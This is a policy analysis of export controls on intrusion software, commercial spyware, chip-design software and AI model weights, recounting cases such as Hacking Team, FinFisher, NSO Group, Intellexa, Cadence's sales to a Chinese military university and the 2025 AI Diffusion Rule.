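The narrower rule provoked much less opposition. BIS received 12 comments on the 2021 text, compared with 264 on the 2015 proposal. Several commenters still found the new rule complicated. Some said the exemption for disclosure was too narrow, because researchers often share methods that do not relate to any particular flaw or incident. BIS answered that much of this sharing, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming a vulnerable product, had never been controlled. General instructions for building exploits are still controlled, unless someone publishes them or the recipient is responsible for fixing a vulnerability.

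BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. It attributed 120 to older entries that the rule amended and 50 to the new entries for hacking tools. BIS got the 50 by applying assumed percentages to the value of all American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services, so it is little more than a guess. The cost covers 29.6 minutes of form-filling for each application, at $30 an hour, and leaves out the work of determining whether a product is on the list, whether the customer counts as a government and whether an exception applies.

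That work is probably most of the burden. Steptoe judged that the rule imposes new obligations on the great majority of companies, which do legitimate security work, to restrict a small share of activity. One commenter told BIS that its $2,520 estimate was far too low. BIS replied that nobody had supplied supporting data or a different figure. Neither side was relying on measured costs, since the rule had been in force for less than three months when BIS repeated its estimate in May 2022. Still, even if the true number of applications were ten times higher than estimated, it would be far below the tens of thousands that Google had feared it alone would need.

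The benefit is harder to measure. Companies file nothing with BIS when they use ACE or turn away a suspicious buyer. The number of refused licences would help, but it would miss the sales that companies never attempted. It would also provide little information about the firms that prompted the controls, since the scandals of the Arab Spring involved European suppliers. The European Union had adopted the 2013 entries by 2015, and Israel's law adopts Wassenaar controls automatically. Hinck notes that revelations about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the EU adopted the controls. An American rule could not have stopped those sales unless the products contained enough American technology to fall under American law.

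## Spyware sold under government licence

The firms behind the spyware scandals of the Arab Spring were European, and the best-known vendor of the following decade was Israeli, so European and Israeli officials, not BIS, decided whether they could export. Unlike anyone trying to control encryption or testing tools, these officials usually knew who the customer was. Commercial spyware is expensive, and its buyers are mostly police forces and intelligence agencies that sign contracts and need training. If officials can judge a customer's purpose in advance for any software, they should be able to do it for spyware.

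### The buyer's promise

Licensing officials rely on an end-use assurance from the buyer. An interior ministry, for example, certifies that it is the final user, that it will not pass the product on, and that it will use it only against serious crime and terrorism. The vendor submits this assurance with its licence application, and officials weigh it against what they know of the product, the ministry and the country. If they approve the application, the ministry installs the system and chooses its targets in secret.

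American officials could learn most of what they needed to know about how a buyer would use encryption from the fact that it was a bank. They can infer much less about how an interior ministry will use spyware, because the same agency may investigate murders and watch dissidents.

The buyer can also stretch the promise, because its own law defines crime and terrorism. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), a study of European surveillance exports, recounts the case of Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In 2012 researchers found that the UAE had targeted him with spyware from two European companies, FinFisher and Hacking Team. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an attempt to infect his phone with Pegasus, made by a third company, NSO Group. Emirati courts have since convicted Mansoor, and he is serving a 15-year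 sentence. The UAE could therefore say that it used the software against a criminal, as promised.

### Hacking Team's licence for 46 countries

Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold governments and intelligence services a program called Remote Control System, which gave them live access to a target's computer or phone.

Italian officials had warnings about Hacking Team before they approved its exports. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* recounts that in March 2014 campaigners sent them Citizen Lab's evidence that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the company's software. The campaigners asked the ministry to impose a catch-all control. The same year, Human Rights Watch documented that Ethiopia had used Hacking Team's product against journalists and opposition members abroad.

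On 3 April 2015 the ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it sell in 46 countries without seeking approval for each sale. The countries included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt and Ethiopia, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked*. Such a licence largely defeats the purpose of an end-use assurance, because officials no longer consider each buyer's promise before a sale.

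Three months later, a breach exposed more than a million emails and most of the company's clients, according to IBTimes UK's *Italy's Hacking Team loses license to sell abroad*. Italy withdrew the global licence in the spring of 2016. IBTimes UK suspected that the leak was the reason, but the ministry cited "changed political circumstances" in some of the company's markets, according to a *Financial Times* report carried in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. Italy was then in a bitter dispute with Egypt over the murder in Cairo of Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher. Evidence that customers were misusing the software had been public for four years, so the timing suggests that relations with Egypt mattered at least as much as the misuse.

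After losing the licence, Hacking Team could still export if it got approval country by country, and its spokesman said that it expected to get approvals outside the European Union, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016). Another Italian firm bought Hacking Team in 2019, and the business continued as Memento Labs.

### FinFisher's sale to Turkey

FinFisher, a group of companies in Munich, sold a similar program called FinSpy. In 2013 researchers found evidence of its products in Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, but Gamma International, which sold them at the time, denied that the programs were FinFisher products.

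In the German case, according to Munich prosecutors, the company never asked for a licence, so the case did not depend on a buyer's promise. WorldECR (2023), a trade journal on export controls, reports the prosecutors' account that managers decided to handle contracts with most countries outside the EU through a Bulgarian company on paper, to create the impression that Munich no longer served those customers, while everything was in fact run from Munich. At the end of January 2015, as the EU's new controls on intrusion tools were taking effect, the group signed a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey with software, hardware, training and technical support.

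In 2017 spyware was used against anti-government protesters in Turkey. Four German organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and the digital-rights site Netzpolitik.org, concluded with a "probability bordering on certainty" that it was FinSpy and filed a criminal complaint, according to DW's *German prosecutors investigate spyware maker*. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), one of the four, says prosecutors opened an investigation in 2019, had offices in Germany and Romania searched in October 2020 and seized the FinFisher companies' accounts. FinFisher had to stop trading, and ECCHR dates its insolvency filing to March 2022. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four managers with deliberately breaking the licensing rules. DW reports that the alleged customer was Turkey's intelligence service.

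Nobody applied for a licence, so German officials never assessed Turkey's intentions. The licence requirement still gave prosecutors a crime they could charge the sellers with in Germany, even though the spying took place in Turkey, and the investigation put the company out of business. This happened about five years after the protesters were targeted, and it depended on private organisations analysing the malware.

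### NSO Group and its Bulgarian affiliate

NSO Group's Pegasus can take over a phone and read its messages, and the company needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry to export it. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but generally follows its control lists. However, its controls on intrusion software are less strict than the 2013 Wassenaar text, as Korzak (2025) notes in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*.

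NSO maintains that its products help prevent "terrorism and crime". In July 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that its customers had used its Pegasus spyware against dozens of journalists, human rights activists and others. According to Human Rights Watch, researchers later found "substantial" evidence that Azerbaijan was a customer and had hacked the phones of journalists, academics and a UN worker in Armenia. EU governments were customers too, and a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2023 that several had used Pegasus in violation of EU law.

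In November 2021 BIS put NSO and three other companies on the Entity List, which meant it would refuse licences to supply them by default, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). NSO said it was "dismayed" and sought a reversal, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer* (2021). The listing treats NSO as the dangerous customer, so it restricts what others may send to NSO, such as American software and equipment, but not what NSO may sell. Israel could still license Pegasus to any buyer it chose, though NSO would find the product harder to build and maintain.

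The listing also did not stop an NSO affiliate from exporting from inside the EU. Circles, which began in Cyprus and is now based in Bulgaria, sells equipment for intercepting calls and tracking phones. It has had the same owner as NSO since 2014. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) describes Bulgarian records of licences that the company received between 2018 and 2023. The licences covered 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the UAE, and the clients included intelligence services, police forces and some private companies. Each licence lasted one year, so officials could regularly reconsider.

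The records show what Bulgaria permitted but do not confirm what Circles delivered, and the company did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions. Bulgaria's economy minister said the ministry had "zero tolerance for abuses". The ministry's public data indicate that Circles also has licences for 2023 to 2028.

### Intellexa and the Greek wiretapping scandal

Tal Dilian, an Israeli who co-founded Circles, later founded Intellexa, which sold phone spyware called Predator. Intellexa was based in Athens and had related companies in several other countries. In 2022 a financial journalist and the leader of a centre-left party in Greece said they had been targeted with Predator. The head of the Greek intelligence service and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs, and investigators later found traces of Predator on dozens of phones, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping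 victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

Dilian says that the company sold only to governments and that those governments were responsible for how they used the product. The Greek government denies any political involvement and has treated the Predator case as a purely private affair. In July 2026 a lawyer for the victims asked prosecutors to reopen a shelved investigation. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) reports that he cited an Israeli court filing in which, he said, Dilian admitted selling Predator to Greek authorities. Both accounts weaken the case for restricting sales to trusted buyers. The government's account implies that a private operator obtained a tool supposedly reserved for states, while the lawyer's implies that a European democracy bought it and somebody used it on journalists and politicians.

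A sale by a Greek company to a Greek agency would not have been an export, so export licensing would not have covered it. The Greek foreign ministry acknowledged in 2022 that Greece had licensed some of Intellexa's foreign sales. In June 2026 the opposition party PASOK asked whether ministries had also issued letters of recommendation that helped the company to export, after a newspaper reported references to such letters (Simits 2026, *Opposition demands answers over alleged state role in Predator scandal*). The claim that ministries issued these letters remains an allegation.

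The United States acted before the Greek courts did. In July 2023 BIS added four companies, in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia, to the Entity List for trafficking in cyber exploits, according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*. In 2024 the US government sanctioned Dilian personally, saying that customers had used the spyware against journalists, dissidents and American officials. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian and three others of breaching the confidentiality of personal data in 2020 and 2021. The court sentenced each to 126 years and eight months, of which they would serve at most eight years. Dilian called the conviction unfounded, and the court set an appeal hearing for December 2026. Eight victims are suing the company and 13 people for €1 million each.

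### The EU's attempt to control spyware by use

In 2021 the EU rewrote its export law, the Dual-Use Regulation, partly because of these scandals. The old law's catch-alls for unlisted products dealt with weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. A country could also control an unlisted product on human-rights grounds, the kind of step campaigners had asked Italy to take in 2014, but it did not have to. Article 5 of the new regulation creates an EU-wide catch-all that requires a licence for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" if they "are or may be intended" for use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. This is an end-use control on a use that the American catch-alls did not cover.

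It can apply in two ways. National officials can tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter. Or an exporter that checks a sale and learns of such a use must tell the officials, who then decide whether to require a licence.

The second route relies on a company to report a problem that might lose it the sale. The regulation does not require exporters to look for risks. The European Commission's October 2024 guidelines suggest warning signs to look for, but Germany's export office is stricter and warns exporters that "passivity does not protect".

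Even this rule depends first on design, because an item counts as cyber-surveillance only if it is "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people. The Swedish company MSAB makes tools that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents, usually over a cable. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the definition because they are not specially designed for covert use. MSAB has sold them to India, where authorities have been accused of hacking activists' phones, although Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that anyone there misused MSAB's products.

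For items that do need a licence, EU governments must take human rights into account. The Dual-Use Regulation requires them to consider the risk of internal repression, the intended use and the chance of diversion, but leaves the decision to them. A separate EU agreement on arms exports requires them to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" of internal repression.

They seldom refuse. The latest annual figures are in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026):

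| Cyber-surveillance items, all EU countries | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The 320 applications in 2024 were for 71 destinations. Most (233) were for systems that intercept telecommunications, and only 18 were for intrusion software.

A low refusal rate may reflect vendors not applying when they expected a refusal, as American encryption companies said they did in the 1990s, rather than careless officials. The figures cannot show which, because the Commission's reporting guidelines have governments list technologies separately from destinations. A reader can see that someone applied to export interception systems and that someone applied to export to a particular country, but not whether it was the same application. The published totals also do not break down approvals and refusals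 by country. The Commission says this is because so few companies export these products that fuller data might identify them.

Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU governments for their data. Seven provided it, while France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, some of the largest exporters, refused or did not answer. In a few cases the numbers were simple enough to match products with countries. Poland, for example, approved interception systems for Rwanda in 2023, although Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry said several agencies had examined the risk of human rights violations and found none.

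### Why the promises failed

Governments have reasons to approve spyware exports, such as good relations with the buyer, help from its intelligence services, and sales for their own companies. Italy approved exports to Egypt while the two countries were on good terms and reconsidered after they fell out, although much the same evidence of misuse was available both times. No higher authority corrects such choices. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that member states "are solely responsible for licensing decisions". A licensing government that buys spyware itself, as several in the EU did with Pegasus, has little interest in asking how other customers use it.

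Officials also made little effort to find out what happened after delivery. An inspector can count the lathes in a factory, but an intelligence agency will not show a foreign inspector its list of targets. Victims rarely know that they have been hacked. In all four cases, the evidence came from journalists, the targets themselves, researchers who examined phones, and whoever broke into Hacking Team's computers, and officials acted later, sometimes much later.

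| Vendor | Early public evidence of misuse | First major official action |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | 2012, in the UAE | 2016, Italy withdrew the global licence |
| FinFisher | 2012, in the UAE | 2020, German authorities searched its offices |
| NSO Group | 2016, in the UAE | 2021, the US put it on the Entity List |
| Intellexa | 2022, in Greece | 2023, the US put it on the Entity List |

The delay has become shorter, but in the last two cases the government that acted was not the one licensing the exports.

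Companies could also choose which country licensed them. Korzak calls moving offices and operations to a country with looser rules "jurisdictional arbitrage". A software company can do this more cheaply than a manufacturer because it has no plant to move. According to prosecutors, FinFisher's Bulgarian company existed largely to produce the right paperwork. Intellexa's group had companies in at least four countries, one of them outside the EU. The EU regulation has the same text in every member state, but 27 authorities issue licences under it, and a vendor needs only one of them to approve.

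Stricter assurances would do little about any of these problems, because a government that wants the sale will accept a well-written promise as readily as a vague one. Publishing licensing decisions would probably help more, since outsiders have done most of the checking so far and could then compare the list of approved buyers with what they find on the phones they examine. The Commission was due to begin a formal evaluation of the regulation in 2026.

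### Where the controls did bite

Licensing law seriously hurt two of the four vendors. FinFisher went out of business, and Hacking Team lost its blanket permission. The 33 refusals in 2023 and 2024 presumably stopped some buyers from getting a product, at least from the seller that was refused. Intellexa's founder faces prison, though the court convicted him under privacy law, not export law.

The system's defenders can also point out that the public mainly sees the abuses. Police who use spyware to catch a murderer have good reason to keep the method secret, and researchers who study infected phones mostly start with activists and journalists who suspect they have been targeted. So nobody knows what share of licensed sales ended in abuse. But in several cases, licensing officials approved sales to customers whose abuses were already public.

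Officials could also control spyware after it was sold, but they seldom did. A copy of PGP kept working whatever the American government did. Spyware, by contrast, usually becomes less effective without new exploits and technical support, because phone makers keep fixing the flaws it depends on. A government could therefore issue short licences and refuse to renew them after evidence of abuse, letting the customer's system decay without having to recover it. Bulgaria's licences for Circles lasted only a year at a time, so officials there had that opportunity.

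## Chip-design software and the military end-use rule

Chip-design software, like spyware, becomes less useful when its vendor stops supporting it, so vendors keep some power over customers after a sale. Most of those customers, however, are ordinary companies making ordinary products. To keep the software from the Chinese military, the US government restricted sales to a named customer from 2015, and for about six weeks in 2025 it required a licence for sales to any customer in China.

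### What the vendors sell and what they keep

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software, hardware and services used to design chips. An advanced chip has billions of transistors, too many for people to draw by hand. Engineers write a description of what the chip should do, and EDA tools turn it into circuits, place them on the silicon, route the wires between them and simulate the result before manufacturing. Vendors also sell emulators (machines that imitate an unfinished chip) and "IP" (ready-made blocks of circuitry).

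Three firms dominate the market for chip-design software: Synopsys and Cadence, both from California, and Siemens EDA, the US-based business of a German group. To catch up, a rival needs good programmers and access to the manufacturing processes of the foundries, the factories that make the chips, because its tools have to match those processes. The tools also have to work with other suppliers' IP. Synopsys warned investors in its 2025 annual report that its products would become less desirable if it lost access to the foundries' processes. Even with that access, a newcomer has to persuade customers to risk an expensive chip on an unproven tool.

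Philip Zimmermann lost control of PGP once other people had copies, but EDA vendors normally license their programs for a fixed term, and a program runs only with a licence key from the vendor. Customers also need updates as foundries change their processes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, gaps in Cadence's systems let three companies on the Entity List, Russia's Mikron and China's Huawei and SMIC, go on downloading its software between 2016 and 2021. The downloads were illegal exports, but Cadence had withheld the keys needed to use most of them.

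A vendor can use this power only against a customer it has identified and is willing to lose.

### The military end-use rule

Most EDA software falls under 3D991, a low-level entry on the Commerce Control List, and an ordinary sale to China needs no licence. A sale to a company on the Entity List does need one, and a sale covered by section 744.21 of the EAR, the military end-use rule, may need one too. BIS first applied that rule to China in 2007.

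The rule requires a licence if the exporter knows that an item will help develop, produce, maintain or operate military goods. For China, it applies only to a specified set of items, unlike the weapons catch-alls. In 2020 BIS added 3D991 software to the set and extended the China rule to cover military users as well as military uses. Military users include the armed forces, the police and intelligence agencies, and anyone else whose work is meant to support a military use. BIS can also tell a company by is-informed letter that particular sales carry too great a risk of military use.

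### Cadence and the university with two names

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, is under China's Central Military Commission. BIS put it on the Entity List on 18 February 2015. According to the Justice Department's charging document, *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, the official reason was that the university had used American processors and circuit boards to build the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers. Officials believed these machines supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

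Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing the same day. But since 2002 Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had been selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which was the university under another name. Cadence's database placed CSCC at 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, an address that does not exist, though there is a 54 Deya Road on the university's campus.

Between September 2015 and September 2020 the subsidiary supplied CSCC 56 times without a licence, according to BIS and the charging document. The Justice Department gave the number as at least 59 in a press release. The total value was $45.3 million, of which software sales made up about 6%.

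| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
| IP | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Hardware with related software, lent | 22 | $9.9 million |
| Software, sold | 17 | $2.6 million |

Many of the staff knew who the customer was. They addressed training invitations for CSCC's engineers to the university's School of Computer, and they installed equipment on its campus, which one technician described as "military based". In May 2015, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees in China, some of whom earned commissions for meeting sales quotas, also hid the connection from Cadence's compliance staff.

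Managers outside the Chinese subsidiary also had clues. In 2017, the vice-president for Asia Pacific told a superior that CSCC was the design arm of the TianHe supercomputer's maker. The superior replied, "Let's sign them up." In April 2020, a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Cadence exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC after that exchange.

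In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter of assurance that no prohibited use or user was involved. Sales continued for another 20 months. A customer that gives a false name has no reason to be more truthful about its purpose, so the letter was almost useless as a check, though it could make Cadence's compliance file look better.

The military end-use rule did more to stop the sales. When BIS widened it in 2020, Cadence's American lawyers began checking Chinese customers more closely, found the links to the university and stopped sales to CSCC that September. Checking names against the Entity List would not have exposed CSCC, because BIS did not add it until June 2022. Having to ask what customers did, and for whom, led the lawyers to evidence that had been in the company's own emails for years.

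Cadence then let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that supplied processors for the TianHe machines and shared staff with CSCC. One Cadence employee called the two "the same customer". Phytium was a separate company and was not yet on the Entity List, but the EAR also forbid dealing in goods that the seller knows were exported illegally. Cadence transferred software and IP until February 2021 and stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March, eight days before BIS added Phytium to the list.

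BIS had sent Cadence a subpoena that February, but the case took more than four years to settle. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy, subject to a judge's approval. The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil penalty was $95.3 million. After each agency credited payments to the other, Cadence owed $140.6 million, about three times the value of the goods. It also had to complete two audits of its export compliance.

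The penalty is serious, and other vendors have reason to notice it, since Synopsys has also received BIS subpoenas about sales to Chinese entities. The law firm Hughes Hubbard sees the case as a response to members of Congress who complained in 2024 that BIS was not using the full legal definition of knowledge, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. But by then the university had already received five years of tools and engineering help. Cadence's 2019 plan for the account promised strong support on an advanced 7-nanometre chip project. Cadence could have cut off the university at any time, but the employees who knew the most about this customer were paid to sell to it.

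### The letters of May 2025

Two months before the settlement, BIS had taken a much broader approach. On 23 May 2025 it told Cadence that it needed a licence to send EDA software and technology in categories 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. According to Cadence's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in Export Compliance Daily (2025), BIS saw an "unacceptable risk" that buyers would put these products to military use in China or pass them on to Chinese military users.

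Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May and described it only as imposing "new export restrictions related to China". Siemens EDA confirmed a similar approach from BIS. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) noted that BIS has typically used such letters for specific items going to specific entities or destinations. These letters went to all three leading vendors and covered all of China, so they worked much like a public regulation, except that customers had no published text to read.

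BIS gave military use as its reason for the letters, but they required licences based on the customer's location. Sales to a Shenzhen company designing chips for washing machines needed a licence just as sales to a missile laboratory did. BIS could still have distinguished between the two when it reviewed applications.

Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts the day it received its letter. It also halted sales in China while the scope of the restrictions was unclear (Trivium China, *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls*, 2025). On 2 July, BIS withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect, and Synopsys began restoring its customers' access (Synopsys, 2025). The restrictions had applied to Cadence for 40 days and to Synopsys for 34.

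Washington and Beijing were then settling a trade dispute in which China had restricted rare-earth exports, and both sides were lifting restrictions. Nothing in the companies' announcements suggests that BIS had changed its view of the military risk. The letters may have been useful in the trade negotiations, but they are hard to defend as an end-use control, because if the risk was unacceptable in May, a trade deal did not reduce it by July. They were also in force too briefly to delay a military project much, especially one whose designers already had working licences.

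### What the vendors lost

The clearest measurement comes from Cadence's results for the quarter that ended on 30 June. Its revenue in China was $120.7 million, down 5.5% from a year earlier and 13% from the previous quarter, while its worldwide revenue rose 20% from a year earlier. The company attributed the fall in China mainly to reduced software deliveries under the licence requirement. The restrictions covered 39 of the quarter's 91 days and did not apply to its hardware.

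Synopsys's losses are harder to isolate. Synopsys (2025) reported revenue of $1.74 billion for the quarter that ended in July, up 14%, but that included two weeks of sales from Ansys, which it had just bought. Investors had expected more, and its shares fell nearly 18.5% after the announcement. According to Reuters, the chief executive blamed weak IP sales largely on problems at a major foundry customer and on export restrictions that disrupted new chip designs in China. He did not say how much each had cost.

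TrendForce reports that China accounted for 14.2% of that quarter's sales, which is about $247 million. That matches Synopsys's average quarter in China the year before, judging from figures in Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs*. Visible Alpha also reported a 29% fall in Chinese revenue, but for a quarter that ended before the letters went out. Its 16% decline for the full year, to $830 million, was a forecast by analysts.

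Synopsys said the harm would outlast the restrictions because Chinese customers had become wary of multi-year commitments, and it predicted a muted 2026 for its IP business. In August 2026 it reported that IP sales were growing again year on year and raised its company-wide forecast (Synopsys, 2026). The lasting damage to total sales was therefore smaller than investors had feared, but these figures do not show whether the Chinese customers came back.

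### What Chinese suppliers gained

Export restrictions can also help foreign competitors by giving customers a reason to switch. Synopsys lists this among its risks, and Chinese customers learned in 2025 that a letter from the US government could interrupt their supply within days. But China was already trying to build its own EDA industry, with government-backed investment funds and policies that favour domestic firms, so the restrictions are not the only cause of any growth since then.

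The growth so far is moderate. Empyrean, a leading Chinese EDA company, had revenue of 960 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 19.3%, according to a brokerage note by 浦 and 陈 (2026), *华大九天(301269)：26Q3业绩明显加速 数字全流程与AI产品布局日益完善*. Its software sales grew by only 4.9% in the first half of the year, when most of the revenue increase came from technical services. Total revenue rose faster in the third quarter, by 29.8%. Tax refunds and subsidies helped that quarter's profit, and without one-off items the company lost 31 million yuan over the nine months.

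Empyrean's nine-month revenue is worth about $143 million. Cadence alone had $260 million in revenue from China in the first half of 2025, even though the restrictions were in force for part of that period. If Chinese designers had abandoned American tools in large numbers after the letters, Empyrean's software sales should have grown much faster than they did.

Investment is a better sign of where the industry is heading. 苏 and 刘 (2026), in *华大九天(301269)：Q3营收增长提速 发布AI平台*, calculate that Empyrean spent 65.6% of its revenue on research and development. Li (2026), in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, describes how it has also been buying into other Chinese firms to fill gaps in its range. The gaps include tools for checking that designs are correct and for placing and wiring circuits, which a designer needs in order to stop relying on the American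 vendors. It is still uncertain whether these purchases will produce a complete set of tools. 苏 and 刘 expect Empyrean's revenue to reach 2.1 billion yuan in 2028, about a third more than they expect for 2026.

American vendors are also still pursuing the Chinese market. In October 2026 Synopsys said it was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to build design tools for customers in China, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), which is based on an interview in Nikkei Asia.

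## AI model weights: the 2025 compute threshold and open releases

A maker of chip-design software can cut off a customer by withholding a licence key. An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers has even more control, because customers send in questions and receive answers without holding the program. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, it gives up that control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can get around the safeguards built into them.

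The United States has put AI weights on its control list only once. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned AI chips, but it also created an entry for weights, 4E091.

### What the entry covered

A model fell under 4E091 if its developer had used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it and had not published the weights. Mince (2025), in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, describes 4E091 as a control on the most advanced "closed-weight" models. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the time, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in under 12 days at full speed, or in about five weeks at a third of full speed, which is closer to what developers achieve.

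The compute threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, officials used it as a proxy for what a model could do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists their concerns as weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, military intelligence and mass surveillance. But the control entry mentioned none of these uses. It sorted models by the computing used to train them, and the rest of the rule sorted recipients by country and headquarters.

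Nobody could send controlled weights to China, Russia or other countries under an American arms embargo. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in the United States or a group of close allies could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. A cancer institute in Shanghai would have faced the same ban as a missile laboratory. The entry would not have stopped the missile laboratory from obtaining a model below the threshold, although other controls, such as the Entity List, might have.

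When the rule appeared, no existing model met the threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Even for models above it, the entry would have forbidden little that developers wanted to do, since a company that has spent heavily on a closed model already has good reason not to give it to a rival. The main new burden would have been the security standards for foreign data centres. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, BIS paired the entry with a presumption that renting out certain cloud services would lead to an illegal export of weights, which also restricted American cloud companies that might help Chinese firms train large models.

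Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker had criticized such thresholds in *Mind the Gap* (2024), arguing that the amount of computing does not reliably indicate what a model can do because developers can match an existing large model with far less. They also objected to the focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Armed forces were already adapting ordinary commercial models for surveillance and for choosing targets, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations excluded nearly all of those models.

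The release of DeepSeek R1 in the same month as the rule supported part of this criticism. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that its Chinese developer, working under American chip restrictions, published a model that rivalled leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. The threshold's one practical advantage was that companies could calculate whether they needed a licence without testing a model for dangerous abilities, but it was a poor indicator of whether the model was dangerous.

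### Why BIS left out published models

The rule did not restrict the publication of weights, as the White House emphasised in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. It also tied the threshold to them, so that the limit would rise as open models advanced. A foreign company could therefore have loosened the American limit by publishing a stronger model. BIS had reasoned similarly about encryption in 2011, when it saw no point in controlling what anyone could download.

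The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had recommended monitoring open models and keeping the option of restricting future ones if their risks came to outweigh their benefits. The January 2025 rule did not use that option. Restricting open models would raise a free-speech question that courts have not settled, as Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

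Like the general exemption for published software, this one gave developers an incentive to publish. The incentive would rarely matter to a company that makes its money by selling access to a closed model.

### Unenforced, then removed

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the decision in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) on the grounds that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections apply much more to the rule's chip limits than to its control on model weights, which covered few models, if any.

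Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, whether the Commerce Department had followed the law when it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

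The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also put new conditions on chips for foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster lists entry 4E091 among the parts that BIS removed. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials had never enforced any of the Diffusion Rule. Entry 4E091 therefore provides no evidence about whether a compute threshold would have kept weights from anyone.

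### Licences that forbid military use

Developers who publish weights can set their own conditions on what the models are used for. Meta's terms for its Llama models barred military use, espionage and weapons development.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had used an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence and decision-making. They had trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues. Two researchers at a state-owned Chinese aircraft maker had also used Llama for work on electronic warfare. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. Reuters could not establish how capable ChatBIT was, and a Meta executive doubted that so little data could have added much.

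A few days later Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so the ban on military use came to depend on which country's military was using it. Governments had made a similar shift with encryption and testing tools, where it was easier to enforce rules about who the customer was than rules about how the software was used.

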